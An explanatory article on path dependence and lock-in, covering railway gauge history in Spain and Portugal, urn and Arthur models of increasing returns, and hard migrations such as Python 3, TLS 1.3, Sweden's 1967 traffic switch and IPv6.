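# Path dependence in institutions and technical systems: why deployed systems become hard to redesign

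## What does it mean for a system to be path dependent or locked in?

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present conditions. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why some technical standards outlast the circumstances that produced them. Political scientists and historians have since applied it to laws, welfare states and constitutions. Lock-in is a related state in which the people involved keep a design because leaving it would cost too much or require an agreement they cannot reach. The width of railway track is an example of both.

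### Stephenson's gauge

Over half of the world's railway routes have a gauge, the distance between the two rails, of 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm). The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces this gauge to the British engineer George Stephenson in *Path Dependence* (2008), an entry in the EH.Net encyclopedia. Stephenson had gained his early experience on primitive horse-drawn tramways serving a few coal mines near Newcastle. He used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, without working out what width would suit steam locomotives. That railway became the model for many of the first railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America, and their builders copied its gauge.

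Railways could easily have adopted a different gauge. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won, or if Stephenson had learned his trade at almost any other mine, the later history of track gauge would have been different, in Puffert's judgment "perhaps far different".

Later engineers did not conclude that Stephenson had happened to choose the best width. From the late 1830s, locomotive builders found that his gauge left too little room for powerful engines that were easy to maintain, and some civil engineers expected broader track to give more capacity, speed and comfort. Railway builders in several new regions therefore chose broader gauges, but changes in locomotive design soon removed much of the advantage. By the 1860s narrow gauges were in fashion, because narrow track could take sharper curves and so needed fewer bridges,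 cuttings and tunnels in rugged country. Each gauge remained in the regions that had built railways while it was in favour. Many railway engineers today would still choose something broader than 1,435 mm if the choice were open, but they do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion.

The waves left North America with six gauges in widespread use by the 1870s, and Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own broad gauge until 1892. North American companies resolved their gauge differences fairly quickly once demand for long-distance traffic grew, partly by forming larger systems and partly by cooperating. But Australia and Argentina each still have three regional standards. Where a region did settle on one gauge, it was always one of the earliest.

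### How a measurement outlives the equipment

None of the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use. The rails and wagons have worn out many times over, so the gauge must have persisted for some reason other than the durability of the equipment.

A system can be locked in partly because of technical interrelatedness, which means that its parts must fit one another, so nobody can change one without changing others. When a railway wagon wears out, its replacement has to fit the existing track. When the track later wears out, the new rails have to fit the existing wagons, including that replacement. A railway almost never replaces all its track and rolling stock at once, so it never has a convenient time to change the gauge.

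Interrelatedness explains why a single railway keeps its gauge. It does not explain why the gauge spread. For that one needs increasing returns: each further adoption of a design makes it more attractive to the next adopter. A company building a new line in the 1840s could match its neighbours' gauge and run trains straight through onto their track. Or it could pick the gauge its engineer preferred, and then pay to move every crate and passenger from one train to another at the junction. New lines nearly always matched. Every line that did so enlarged the network that the next company would want to join. (The economist W. Brian Arthur built a formal model of this process.)

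After some decades of this, a gauge has an installed base: the users, equipment, skills, contracts and rules that people have built around it. The installed base largely determines the switching cost, which is everything that someone must spend or give up to move from one design to another. For a railway, this includes new sleepers and axles, the traffic it loses while the line is shut, and the work of coordinating with other railways. A company that converts alone may gain little and may even cut itself off from its neighbours, so it has to persuade them to convert at about the same time.

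In the 1980s, the economist Paul David described three conditions for path dependence. The first two, interrelated parts and increasing returns, make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive. The third is what he called the "quasi-irreversibility of investment", meaning that people who change course can't recover the money they put into equipment or the years they spent learning a skill.

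### Why Spain has not converted

Spain and Portugal use a gauge of 1,668 mm, so trains meet a break of gauge at the French border. This break has become more costly as Spain's economy has become more integrated with the rest of the European Union. By the time the cost was clear, Spain had a national network to convert. Puffert reports that conversion had been ruled out at the time of writing because it would cost an estimated $5 billion or so.

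Recent estimates are much higher. In July 2026 it emerged that Spain's transport ministry had told the EU it would not unify the network's gauges. *Asturias apuesta por mejorar las vías de ancho ibérico* (Fernández, 2026) reports that the ministry put the cost of converting all the Iberian-gauge track, more than 13,000 km, at over €20 billion, and the total benefit at about €40 million a year. At that rate, repaying the cost would take 500 years, before any interest. *España rechaza el gran plan ferroviario de Europa* (Handley, 2026) gives a cost of up to €30 billion. The ministry's figures deserve some caution because it was defending a refusal, but they would have to be badly wrong to make conversion worthwhile. Even with a benefit ten times as large, repayment would take 50 years.

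Spain's ministry considered converting only the lines that carry international traffic, but rejected the idea because it would isolate more than 5,000 km of other track. Portugal's infrastructure manager looked at the same idea, and its estimates show how interrelatedness affects the cost. *Infraestruturas de Portugal opts to retain Iberian gauge* (Bustos, 2026) reports that converting the 1,500 km of the main European corridor would cost €6 billion to €6.5 billion, while converting nearly the whole network of about 2,500 km would cost €6.4 billion to €6.9 billion. The last thousand kilometres add only about €0.4 billion. One likely reason is that a split network needs equipment that a uniform one does not: eight terminals for moving freight between trains, 17 installations for changing gauge, and rolling stock that can run on both widths. Either plan would take between 17 and 30 years, with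 closures that might push passengers and freight onto the roads permanently.

More money alone would also not let Portugal convert, because its trains connect to the rest of Europe through Spain. If Portugal switched to standard gauge and Spain did not, Portugal would have an isolated standard-gauge network on a broad-gauge peninsula, so Portugal holds that any change must be agreed with Spain. The European Commission would like a uniform gauge, but current EU rules do not oblige either country to adopt one, according to RTP's *Portugal e Espanha recusam mudar rede ferroviária para bitola europeia* (2026). Portugal's case meets both parts of the definition of lock-in, since conversion costs too much and requires an agreement that the two countries have not reached.

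This kind of lock-in is a matter of degree and need not cover everything a country builds. Spain chose standard gauge for its high-speed lines, starting with the Madrid to Seville line, which opened in 1992. Iberian gauge's share of the Spanish network fell from 80.6% in 2010 to 70.5% in 2024, according to figures from Spain's competition regulator in Upply's *Spain a new deal for combined transport to Europe*. The argument over the old lines continues. In December 2026 the regional government of Galicia proposed converting its lines in phases, starting between Ourense and Santiago, according to Europa Press' *La Xunta propone cambiar por fases el ancho de vía ferroviario* (2026).

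### A broad sense and a narrow one

Writers do not always mean the same thing by "path dependent." In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) complained that clear definitions were rare and that usage shifted between a broad conception and a narrow one.

In 1996 the historian William Sewell defined path dependence broadly, as the claim that what happens earlier in a sequence affects which outcomes are possible later. This is a weak claim, and Pierson thought it often amounted to little more than saying that history matters. But it does have some content, as Pierson shows with an example from the sociologist Andrew Abbott about a group that has organised 40% of its potential members. The group is growing if the figure used to be 10% and collapsing if it used to be 100%, so anyone who knows only the present figure will misread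 it. Sewell's version doesn't imply that a path is hard to leave. Early events may matter because they provoke a reaction in the opposite direction, as when a collapse in membership sets off a recruiting drive.

In 1997 the political scientist Margaret Levi defined path dependence narrowly, to mean that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". Levi preferred the image of a tree to that of a path. A climber can turn back and clamber across to another branch, and must do so if the chosen branch dies, but tends to follow the branch on which the climb began. Pierson adopts this narrower sense and ties it to increasing returns, where each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely because the benefits of continuing grow relative to those of the alternatives.

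The track gauge is path dependent in both senses, while many other things are path dependent only in Sewell's. The simplest way to avoid confusion is to use "path dependence" for any process whose outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and "increasing returns" when claiming that the process reinforces itself. Pierson would object that the wide usage has made the concept less clear, which is a fair objection when an author never says which mechanism is at work. A claim that an arrangement is hard to reverse needs evidence about what reversing it would take, beyond evidence that it has a history.

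When economists say that a path-dependent outcome depends on more than present conditions, they mean conditions such as the state of technology and what people want, which a planner would consider when starting from bare ground. The rails already in the Spanish ground are also a present condition, but they are not the kind economists have in mind. Two countries could have the same technology and wants but different gauges, and only their histories would explain the difference.

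Puffert makes the economists' meaning more exact by using a related idea from mathematics, the non-ergodic process, in which the probabilities of the long-run outcomes change as the process unfolds. Before Stephenson won his contract, 5 feet 6 inches had a real chance of becoming the world's most common railway gauge. After a few decades of building in the other width, it had very little chance. In an ergodic process, the effects of an accident like Stephenson's contract would fade, leaving the probabilities of the long-run outcomes unchanged.

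### Old designs that are not locked in

An old design is not necessarily locked in, since people may keep it because it is still the best available. One way to tell is to ask what someone with no installed base would choose today. Spain's high-speed lines come close to such a case. Planners laying new track chose standard gauge (1,435 mm), which suggests that the older lines keep 1,668 mm because of the existing system around them and not because the width suits Spanish conditions. This doesn't show that 1,435 mm is the better width for a train, because standard gauge is attractive largely for the size of the network that already uses it, which is bigger than Spain's older one.

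People also keep inferior equipment for a time because they have already paid for it. An old locomotive stays in service as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence. It ends when the equipment wears out and the owner can buy something different. Under lock-in, the owner can't switch designs even then, because the replacement must fit the rest of the system. If the old design disappears along with the old machines, sunk cost was enough to explain why it lasted. Stephenson's gauge is locked in by this test, since it has remained in use through nearly two centuries of equipment replacement.

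None of this makes lock-in a mistake on anyone's part. The Spanish ministry may be quite right to refuse, given the network it has.

### From rails to rules

An institution is a set of rules that structures what people do, such as a currency system, a voting procedure or a constitution. Economists use the word for the "rules of the game" in an economy, and it applies to politics in the same way. Puffert expects path dependence in institutions to resemble path dependence in technology, since a rule, like a railway gauge, is valuable partly because other people use it too. Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to increasing returns. Political institutions are often built to resist change, and those who hold authority can use it to strengthen their own position, which makes the next contest easier to win.

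The US Constitution is an obvious candidate. Delegates wrote it in Philadelphia in 1787. The first three of its seven original articles set up Congress, the presidency and the federal courts. It has gained 27 amendments, ten of them in 1791 and the latest in 1992, and adding another requires far wider agreement than passing an ordinary law. When a case depends on what a clause means, judges decide, and they can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Constitution.

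The terms used for the railway also fit the Constitution fairly well. Its installed base includes more than two centuries of statutes and court decisions, and the offices and careers that people have built on them. Its parts are also interrelated. For instance, each state's number of electoral votes depends on its number of senators, so changing that number would also change how Americans choose a president.

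A constitution differs from a railway in two ways, though. The US Constitution sets out the procedure for its own amendment, whereas no law of mechanics determines how many railway companies must consent before one of them moves its rails. People can also come to interpret a phrase written in 1787 differently without changing its wording, which isn't possible with a gauge of 1,668 mm.

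## How can small early events decide which design wins?

Increasing returns explain why one railway gauge spreads across a region, but not which one. The economist Alfred Marshall met this problem in 1890, when he considered several firms whose costs all fell as they grew. One of them would take the market, but Marshall could say only that it would be "whatever firm first gets a good start". In the 1980s W. Brian Arthur proposed treating the growth of a market as a sequence of choices subject to small random events. If history were rerun, different events might lead a different firm to dominate. The *Economic Journal* published the idea in 1989.

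### The Pólya urn

The simplest process of this sort uses an urn of coloured balls. The mathematician George Pólya introduced it in the 1920s to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the colours stand for two competing designs, each draw represents a new customer who copies a randomly chosen earlier customer.

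The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After two draws, the urn holds three reds and one black with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, three blacks and one red with the same probability, and two of each with the remaining 1/3. Every possible number of red balls is equally likely after any number of draws, so an urn that has grown to 100 balls is as likely to hold one red ball as 50 or 99.

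Yet the share of red balls in any single run settles down, because each new ball changes the share by less than the one before, and the changes have no average direction, so they tend to cancel. Shrinking alone would not be enough, since steps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on eventually add up to any distance if they all go the same way. Bendor, Huberman and Wu (2018), in *Management Fads, Pedagogies, and other Soft Technologies*, give the example of 100 people, 70 of whom have chosen A. The next person picks A with probability 70%, raising its share to 71/101, and otherwise lowers it to 70/101. The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 70%.

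The share of red settles at different values in different runs because nothing pulls it towards any particular value. An urn at 20% red has no more tendency to move than one at 70%. If each draw instead added a ball of the opposite colour, a surplus of red would bring in more black, and every run would end near an even split.

Early draws affect the final share most because the urn holds few balls. The first draw moves the expected final share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The final share becomes less uncertain as the urn fills. Pemantle's formula for its distribution gives a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points when 7 of 10 balls are red, about 5 points when 70 of 100 are red, and about 1.5 points when 700 of 1,000 are red. A person who joined at that last stage would see a stable market and might well suppose that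 it had been heading for 70% all along.

However, the urn is not path dependent in the strictest sense. Page (2005) points out in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that only the number of draws of each colour matters, not their order. Three reds followed by a black leave the same urn as a black followed by three reds, and both sequences have a probability of 1/20. An early red ball counts the same as any other ball in the urn, but it has so much influence because it makes later reds more likely.

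### Shared markets and monopolies

In Pólya's urn, both designs nearly always survive. Whether one takes the whole market depends on how strongly newcomers respond to popularity. If the chance of choosing a design is proportional to the square of its market share, a design with 60% of the market attracts 69% of newcomers. This raises its share, which attracts an even larger proportion of newcomers. Pemantle notes that for any power above one, one design ends up with a monopoly, and chance fluctuations near the start determine which one.

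Imitation can also be too weak to produce a lasting winner, so evidence that people copy one another is not enough to show that a market will lock in. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) considers customers who each consult three earlier adopters and usually follow the majority. If they follow it less than five times in six, the market drifts back to an even split whatever happened early on. If they follow it nine times in ten, one design ends up with about 85% of the market and the other with about 15%.

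### Arthur's four properties

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The drivers have no preference between left and right, but each gains by using the side that most others use. Before long, everyone drives on the same side.

Even someone who knew exactly what the island's drivers wanted could not have predicted which side of the road they would settle on, because the outcome might have depended on a dog running into the road or the placing of a traffic light. Such accidents do not average out as more cars arrive, so the process is non-ergodic. The result is also inflexible, since a small payment would not persuade individual drivers to switch sides and face oncoming traffic. It may also be inefficient, because the island might have been better off with the other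 side.

The same reasoning makes it risky to explain a design's success by its merits after it has won. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turned anticlockwise. Clockmakers had abandoned that convention by about 1550, though it would be hard to argue that clockwise hands tell the time better.

All four properties depend on increasing returns. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, has diminishing returns, because builders use the best dam sites first and each further dam costs more per unit of power. Customers then have a reason to choose whichever power source has fallen behind in market share, so the shares end up about the same whatever the order of events.

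### A race between two technologies

Arthur made the argument exact with a model of two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B. Each must choose as soon as their old machine wears out, and keeps the new one for good. The "small events" are whatever determines the order in which the old machines fail. Arthur claimed only that an observer who knows everything else about the market does not know these events, not that they are random in themselves.

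Puffert gives a version with numbers, adapted from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 0.1 per earlier adoption of A | 8 + 0.1 per earlier adoption of B |
| Prefers B | 8 + 0.1 per earlier adoption of A | 10 + 0.1 per earlier adoption of B |

At first everyone picks their favourite. Someone who prefers B gives up 2 units of payoff by choosing A, but a lead of more than 20 adoptions for A makes up for that. At a lead of exactly 20 the payoffs tie, and we can assume that people still choose their favourite. Once either design is 21 adoptions ahead, everyone chooses it, and each new adoption lengthens its lead, so the market is locked in.

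Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Mathematicians call this a random walk, and they call the points +21 and −21 absorbing barriers because a walk that reaches either one cannot come back. The walk eventually reaches a barrier with probability one, and from an even start this takes 21 × 21 = 441 arrivals on average.

The chance that A wins from a given lead is easy to derive. The next arrival moves the lead up one or down one with equal probability, so A's chance at any lead must be the average of its chances at the leads on either side. That is only possible if the chance rises in equal steps. It is 0 at −21 and 1 at +21, which are 42 steps apart, so from a lead of x the chance is (x + 21)/42. A lead of 10 gives 31/42, or about 74%. (The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the same barriers but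 prints this formula the wrong way round, with B's chance in place of A's.)

Each arrival before lock-in therefore changes a technology's chance of winning by the same 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points, and later arrivals don't change it at all. In the urn, by contrast, the influence of a draw fades gradually. Order also matters here in the strict sense that Page requires. Suppose there are 200 adopters, 100 of each type. If the two types alternate, neither technology ever leads by more than one, but if 21 people who prefer A come first, all 200 adopt A.

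Without increasing returns, the accidents average out. If earlier adoptions didn't affect payoffs, everyone would choose the technology they preferred. After 10,000 arrivals, one technology would typically lead by about 100, leaving each market share only half a percentage point from 50%.

However, lock-in may take a long time. Halving the feedback from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the required lead from 21 to 41 and the average wait from 441 arrivals to 1,681. Simulations in *Competing Technologies* (2010) show the same effect with different numbers. The market locked in every time at the original feedback strength, but when that strength was halved, it often failed to lock in within 10,000 adopters.

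Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova (2017), in *Dynamic Increasing Returns and Innovation Diffusion*, complain that economists have mostly studied where urn models end up and not how they get there. They calibrated an urn model to the replacement of steamships by motor ships in Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Spain, where motor ships took 8 to 18 years to go from a quarter of the merchant fleet to half. Simulated markets that lock in tend to follow the S-shaped curve that economists see when real technologies spread, which is evidence that increasing returns can produce a realistic curve. But the study offers hardly any evidence that diesel won by luck, because Dosi and colleagues had to assume that new buyers were initially as likely to choose steam as diesel.

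### What a real advantage does

So far the two technologies have been equally popular. Suppose instead that a fraction p of arrivals prefers A. The standard solution for a random walk of this kind, which gamblers know as the "gambler's ruin" problem, gives A's chance from an even start as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)²¹). Quite small differences in popularity have large effects:

| Arrivals who prefer A | A's chance from an even start | A's chance if B leads by 10 |
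|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 26% |
| 51% | 70% | 44% |
| 55% | 98.5% | 89% |
| 60% | 99.98% | 99% |

With 51% support, A's lead grows on average by one adoption for every 50 arrivals, so A would need about 1,050 arrivals to build a lead of 21 through popularity alone. Random swings usually decide the winner well before that. With 55% support, A needs only about 210 arrivals, and chance seldom changes the outcome. Because small accidents decide mainly close contests, a historian who attributes an outcome to a chance event needs some evidence that the contest was close when the event happened.

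The strength of the feedback determines how evenly split support must be for small early events to decide the winner. If each adoption added 0.5 to the payoff instead of 0.1, a lead of 5 would lock the market, and a technology with 55% support would win only about 73% of the time. Stronger feedback locks the market sooner, after fewer people have chosen.

Merit matters even more if some people always judge for themselves. In Bendor and colleagues' model, each adopter's probability of choosing A is a weighted average of A's current share and the probability that an independent judge would choose it. If independent judgment has any weight at all, A's share converges on the judges' probability in every run, but this can be extremely slow. If 70% of independent judges would pick A, the market starts evenly split, and imitation has 90% of the weight, their equation gives A an average share of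 about 59% after 1,000 adopters and still below 65% after a million. In Arthur's market, even this slow correction stops past the barrier, because nobody then acts on a preference for the losing technology.

### The cost of moving the market

In the first set of payoffs neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur used a second set to show that a market can lock in to the worse one. All adopters now have the same tastes:

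| Earlier adoptions of that technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A (10 + 0.1 per adoption) | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B (4 + 0.3 per adoption) | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The next compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A, as does everyone after that, so chance plays no part in the outcome. If everyone had chosen B, each adopter from the 32nd onwards would have had a higher payoff than under A, and the group's total payoff would have been higher from the 62nd adopter onwards.

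Suppose that a government decides to draw newcomers to B by paying each of them the difference. If 100 people have already adopted A, the first newcomer gets 20 from A and 4 from B, and so needs a payment of 16. Each adoption of B then improves it by 0.3, so the next newcomer needs 15.7, and the payments fall until B can attract people without help. Adding them up gives the bill:

| Existing adoptions of A | First payment | Newcomers who need paying | Total bill | Newcomers before B matches A in total |
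|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 63 | 61 |
| 100 | 16 | 54 | 435 | 161 |
| 300 | 36 | 120 | 2,178 | 361 |

Tripling A's installed base from 100 to 300 multiplies the total subsidy by five, because more newcomers need a payment and each needs a larger one. The last column shows the break-even point, where the newcomers' combined payoffs from B, excluding subsidies, match what they would have got by continuing with A. Each existing adoption of A also delays this point by one newcomer.

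These figures assume that nobody adopts A once the payments begin and that no one promotes A in response. They also assume that existing users of A keep their machines, so they exclude the cost of replacing those machines and retraining their users. The least realistic assumption is that the government knows how good B will become, since hardly anyone has used B at the outset.

The example also shows what Arthur meant by inflexibility. After 100 adoptions of A, offering every newcomer 15 units to choose B would have no effect, while a standing offer of 17 would move the whole market to B. Arthur says a government that wants to keep both road and rail freight healthy is similarly on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy fails to revive the weaker one and a large subsidy drives out the stronger.

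### What Arthur left out

Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. For example, its payoffs rise without limit. If the benefits of experience stop growing at some point, the two technologies may end up sharing the market. Other omissions matter more for whether people would stay with a worse design.

One is foresight, which alone would not help in the second example, because the first adopter gets 4 from B however good it later becomes. Foresight matters when a person's payoff also depends on later adoptions, as it does for a railway choosing a gauge. People then try to guess what others will choose, and Arthur thought that an expectation based on very little evidence could fulfil itself. The 1989 paper concludes that rational expectations can make lock-in more likely.

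Arthur also assumed that nobody owns either technology. An owner of B could sell it below cost to the first 20 adopters and recover the money from later ones, and would have good reason to do so before A had many users. A may also have an owner who could do the same. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the later theory of this strategy, called "penetration pricing".

Finally, Arthur's adopters choose one at a time and make no agreements. If a hundred of them could commit to B together and compensate those who went first, they would all be better off. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis based their critique of Arthur largely on foresight, promotion and coordination of this kind. Puffert reports that Kenneth Arrow, in a foreword to Arthur's collected papers, took the model to apply where people's expectations rest on limited information. Information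 is often limited when a technology is new, which is also when the market would be easiest to move.

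## Why are technical systems hard to replace once people depend on them?

The subsidy cost Arthur described covered only newcomers, and existing users of technology A kept the machines they had. In practice, those users are often harder to switch. Even software can be hard to replace, although it has no rails or other physical parts to replace, a new copy costs almost nothing, and its makers can send one to every user overnight. Much of the internet, for example, still depends on an addressing scheme that went into use in 1983.

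Technical systems such as railways are hard to replace partly because their parts must fit one another. People also can't recover the money they spent on the old design or the effort they put into learning it, as with typists who learned on a QWERTY keyboard. Some changes are worth making only if many people make them at about the same time. And once a system has many users, some of them will rely on behavior that its designers never promised.

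### Behaviour that nobody promised

One program uses another through an interface, the set of requests it can make and the replies it can expect. In principle, the maintainers may change anything that the interface's documentation leaves out. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who worked on replacing low-level parts of the company's software, concluded that in practice they can't. His observation, which programmers now call Hyrum's law, is that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody" (quoted in Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum’s Law Mean for API Design?*).

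*Hyrum's Law* (tom1299, 2022) gives a simple example from the book *Software Engineering at Google*. Suppose a program stores customers in a hash table, which files each item at a position computed from its contents. The documentation doesn't guarantee any particular order, but the list comes out the same way every time, so somebody writes code that relies on that order. Switching to a faster hash table that returns the same customers in a different order would break that code.

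The Python and Go programming languages dealt with this problem in opposite ways. In 2016 a more compact memory layout happened to make Python's dictionaries keep their entries in the order the program added them. Two years later the developers officially guaranteed that order. Go's designers instead made the order vary at random so nobody could come to rely on it.

The more programs depend on a system, the more likely a change is to break at least one of them. If a change has a 0.1% chance of breaking each program, and the programs break independently, the probability that all n keep working is 0.999ⁿ.

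| Dependent programs | Chance that nothing breaks | Average number broken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 10 |

A maintainer whose component has 10,000 dependent programs would have to reduce the risk of breaking each one to about 0.007% to have even a 50% chance of breaking nothing. The risk also accumulates with repeated changes, so ten such changes to a component with 1,000 dependents are as likely to break something as one change to a component with 10,000.

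Real programs tend to break together because many of them share the same libraries (collections of ready-made code). If the 10,000 programs all reach the component through 100 libraries, and each library has the 0.1% chance of breaking, there is about a 90% chance that nothing breaks. But when a library breaks, about 100 programs break with it, and the average number of broken programs is still ten.

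An improvement may be worth making even if it breaks ten out of 10,000 programs, but the maintainer seldom knows which ten or what they do. Google keeps most of its code in one shared repository, so an engineer there can search for the affected programs and repair them. The maintainer of a public software library usually can't do this because they don't know who its users are.

### Python 3 and the wait for libraries

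In December 2008 Python's developers released version 3 of the language, which they had deliberately made incompatible with programs written for version 2. They did this mainly to give text and raw bytes separate data types. Python 2 used one type for both, so a program could handle English names for years and then crash on the first accented letter.

Python 3 also changed some smaller things. The old way of printing a line now caused an immediate error, which was easy to find and fix. The change to division was more dangerous because an old program could run without an error and produce different answers. For example, dividing 7 by 2 gave 3 in Python 2 but gives 3.5 in Python 3.

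Python's developers supplied a tool that translated Python 2 code into Python 3, and expected each project to convert once. But a Python program and its libraries must all run on the same version of the language, so a project could not switch until every library it used had switched. Library maintainers had little reason to hurry while their users were still on Python 2.

The arithmetic behind Hyrum's law also applies to a program that can't convert until all its libraries have. If it uses 30 libraries and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all 30 are ready is only 4%. If each has a 99% chance, it rises to 74%. Most libraries could therefore have converted while most large programs still could not, and the last few library conversions would allow many programs to convert at once.

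Programmers solved this problem by writing code that ran under both Python 2 and Python 3, so a library could support the new version without dropping users of the old one. A small library called six (two times three) hid many of the differences. In 2012, Python's developers restored a piece of Python 2 notation to Python 3 purely to make shared code easier to write.

The developers also planned to end support in 2015, but in 2014 they postponed the date to 2020. The delay probably made the new deadline less credible, but they kept to it. By 2019 about nine in ten Python developers mainly used version 3, and important libraries had stopped issuing new releases for version 2. The move was nearly complete, but it had taken more than eleven years. Old Python 2 programs still run, though the developers no longer fix security holes in version 2.

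### TLS 1.3 in disguise

TLS is the protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Replacing it should have been easier than replacing Python 2, because a browser and a server can each support several versions and select a shared one at the start of every connection, so they don't all have to upgrade at the same time.

TLS 1.2, the 2008 version of the protocol that secures web connections, was hard to replace partly because some of the equipment between browsers and servers belonged to neither side. Companies and schools install firewalls and filters that inspect passing traffic, and some manufacturers had assumed that the opening messages of a connection would always look like those of TLS 1.2. When browser makers tried out drafts of TLS 1.3, some of this equipment cut the connection. Some servers also closed the connection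 when a browser offered a version number they didn't recognise, although the standard required them to reply with the highest version they supported.

These failures affected only a small minority of connections, but that was enough to stop a browser maker. When a website stopped loading, users would blame the browser rather than a school's network filter, especially if a rival browser still worked.

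So the designers made TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. The field that used to hold the version number now always holds the number for TLS 1.2, and the real version appears in an extension that older servers ignore. The opening exchange looks like two computers resuming a TLS 1.2 session. It can include a session identifier that has no function and a change-of-cipher message that the recipient discards.

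The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, and most encrypted web connections now use it. TLS 1.3 changed the encryption a great deal, so it did break from the old design. But the version field can never again be used for its original purpose, and every connection disguised as an older version of TLS carries a few extra bytes to maintain the disguise.

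Google's engineers also prepared for the next upgrade by making their browser add random, meaningless values to the lists of options it sends. Equipment that can't handle an unfamiliar value then fails immediately, while its maker can still fix it. Go's designers shuffled their lists for much the same reason.

### Sweden changes sides

None of these methods would have worked for road traffic, because drivers cannot safely change sides a few at a time. Everyone on Arthur's island would have had to switch at once, as drivers in Sweden did on 3 September 1967.

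In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. But Norway and Finland drove on the right, and about five million vehicles a year crossed Sweden's borders with them. More than 90% of Swedish drivers also had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. On narrow roads, these drivers could not see past the vehicle in front before overtaking, and many collided head-on.

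Parliament overrode the referendum in 1963, partly because the installed base of cars had tripled from 500,000 to 1.5 million and forecasters expected it to reach 2.8 million by 1975. Workers spent the next four years preparing a second set of road markings under black tape and a second set of traffic signals under black plastic. They replaced or moved about 350,000 signs. Bus operators bought more than 1,000 new buses with doors on the other side and altered about 8,000 old ones.

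That night the government banned non-essential traffic from one o'clock until six. Any vehicle still on the road had to stop at 4.50, cross carefully to the other side, stop again and wait until five. The police recorded 157 minor accidents that day, and there were slightly fewer accidents the following Monday than on a normal Monday. People drove very carefully for a while, but by 1969 the accident rate had returned to its earlier level.

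Sweden's road traffic switched completely from the left to the right. The country's trains still run on the left because they have their own tracks and did not need to switch with the cars. Trams had to match the road traffic, and Stockholm replaced those in its centre with buses.

When Sweden switched to driving on the right, it had one legislature with authority over every road, and its neighbours had already switched. Portugal would have neither advantage in changing its railway gauge, since it would have to convert before Spain or at the same time.

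### The internet's first change of protocol

The internet's predecessor, the ARPANET, also changed over on a fixed date. Its original protocol, NCP, allowed at most 256 computers. On 1 January 1983, the US defence officials who ran the network replaced NCP with TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses. Only about 400 machines had to change, according to InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline*.

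The officials could also shut off anyone who refused. Vint Cerf, a designer of TCP/IP, recalled in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, a 2009 message to an internet history mailing list, that they disabled the old protocol twice in 1982 to prove it.

Even so, the change was less abrupt than Sweden's. Andy Malis, who wrote the code that discarded NCP traffic, also kept a list of computers granted extensions, according to a message that Fidelman (2013) quotes in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*. Computers could run both protocols during the preceding months, so 1 January was the deadline for moving, not the moment when everyone moved. One account that Bortzmeyer cites describes "cutoff day" as the better term.

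### IPv6, thirty years on

IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that took over in 1983, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. By 1990 engineers could see that this was too few. They chose a successor, IPv6, in 1994 and published its first specification in December 1995, according to APNIC Labs (2025). IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, which provides enough addresses for any foreseeable number of devices.

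Apart from its longer addresses, IPv6 closely resembles IPv4, but the two cannot communicate directly because a 128-bit address does not fit in a 32-bit space. The engineers planned for every network to run both protocols until everyone had IPv6, then drop IPv4. They expected to finish before the old addresses ran out, but the central pool ran out in early 2011, and in 2012 only about 0.5% of internet users had IPv6. These figures come from *The IPv6 transition* (2024), a history published by APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific.

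The plan to replace IPv4 with IPv6 gave nobody a good reason to switch first. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, and anyone who adopted it still had to keep IPv4 to reach everyone who hadn't. Programmers saw no point in supporting IPv6 if operating systems lacked it, operating system makers saw no point if internet providers didn't offer it, and providers saw no point without programs that would use it. Very little changed even after the main operating systems added it.

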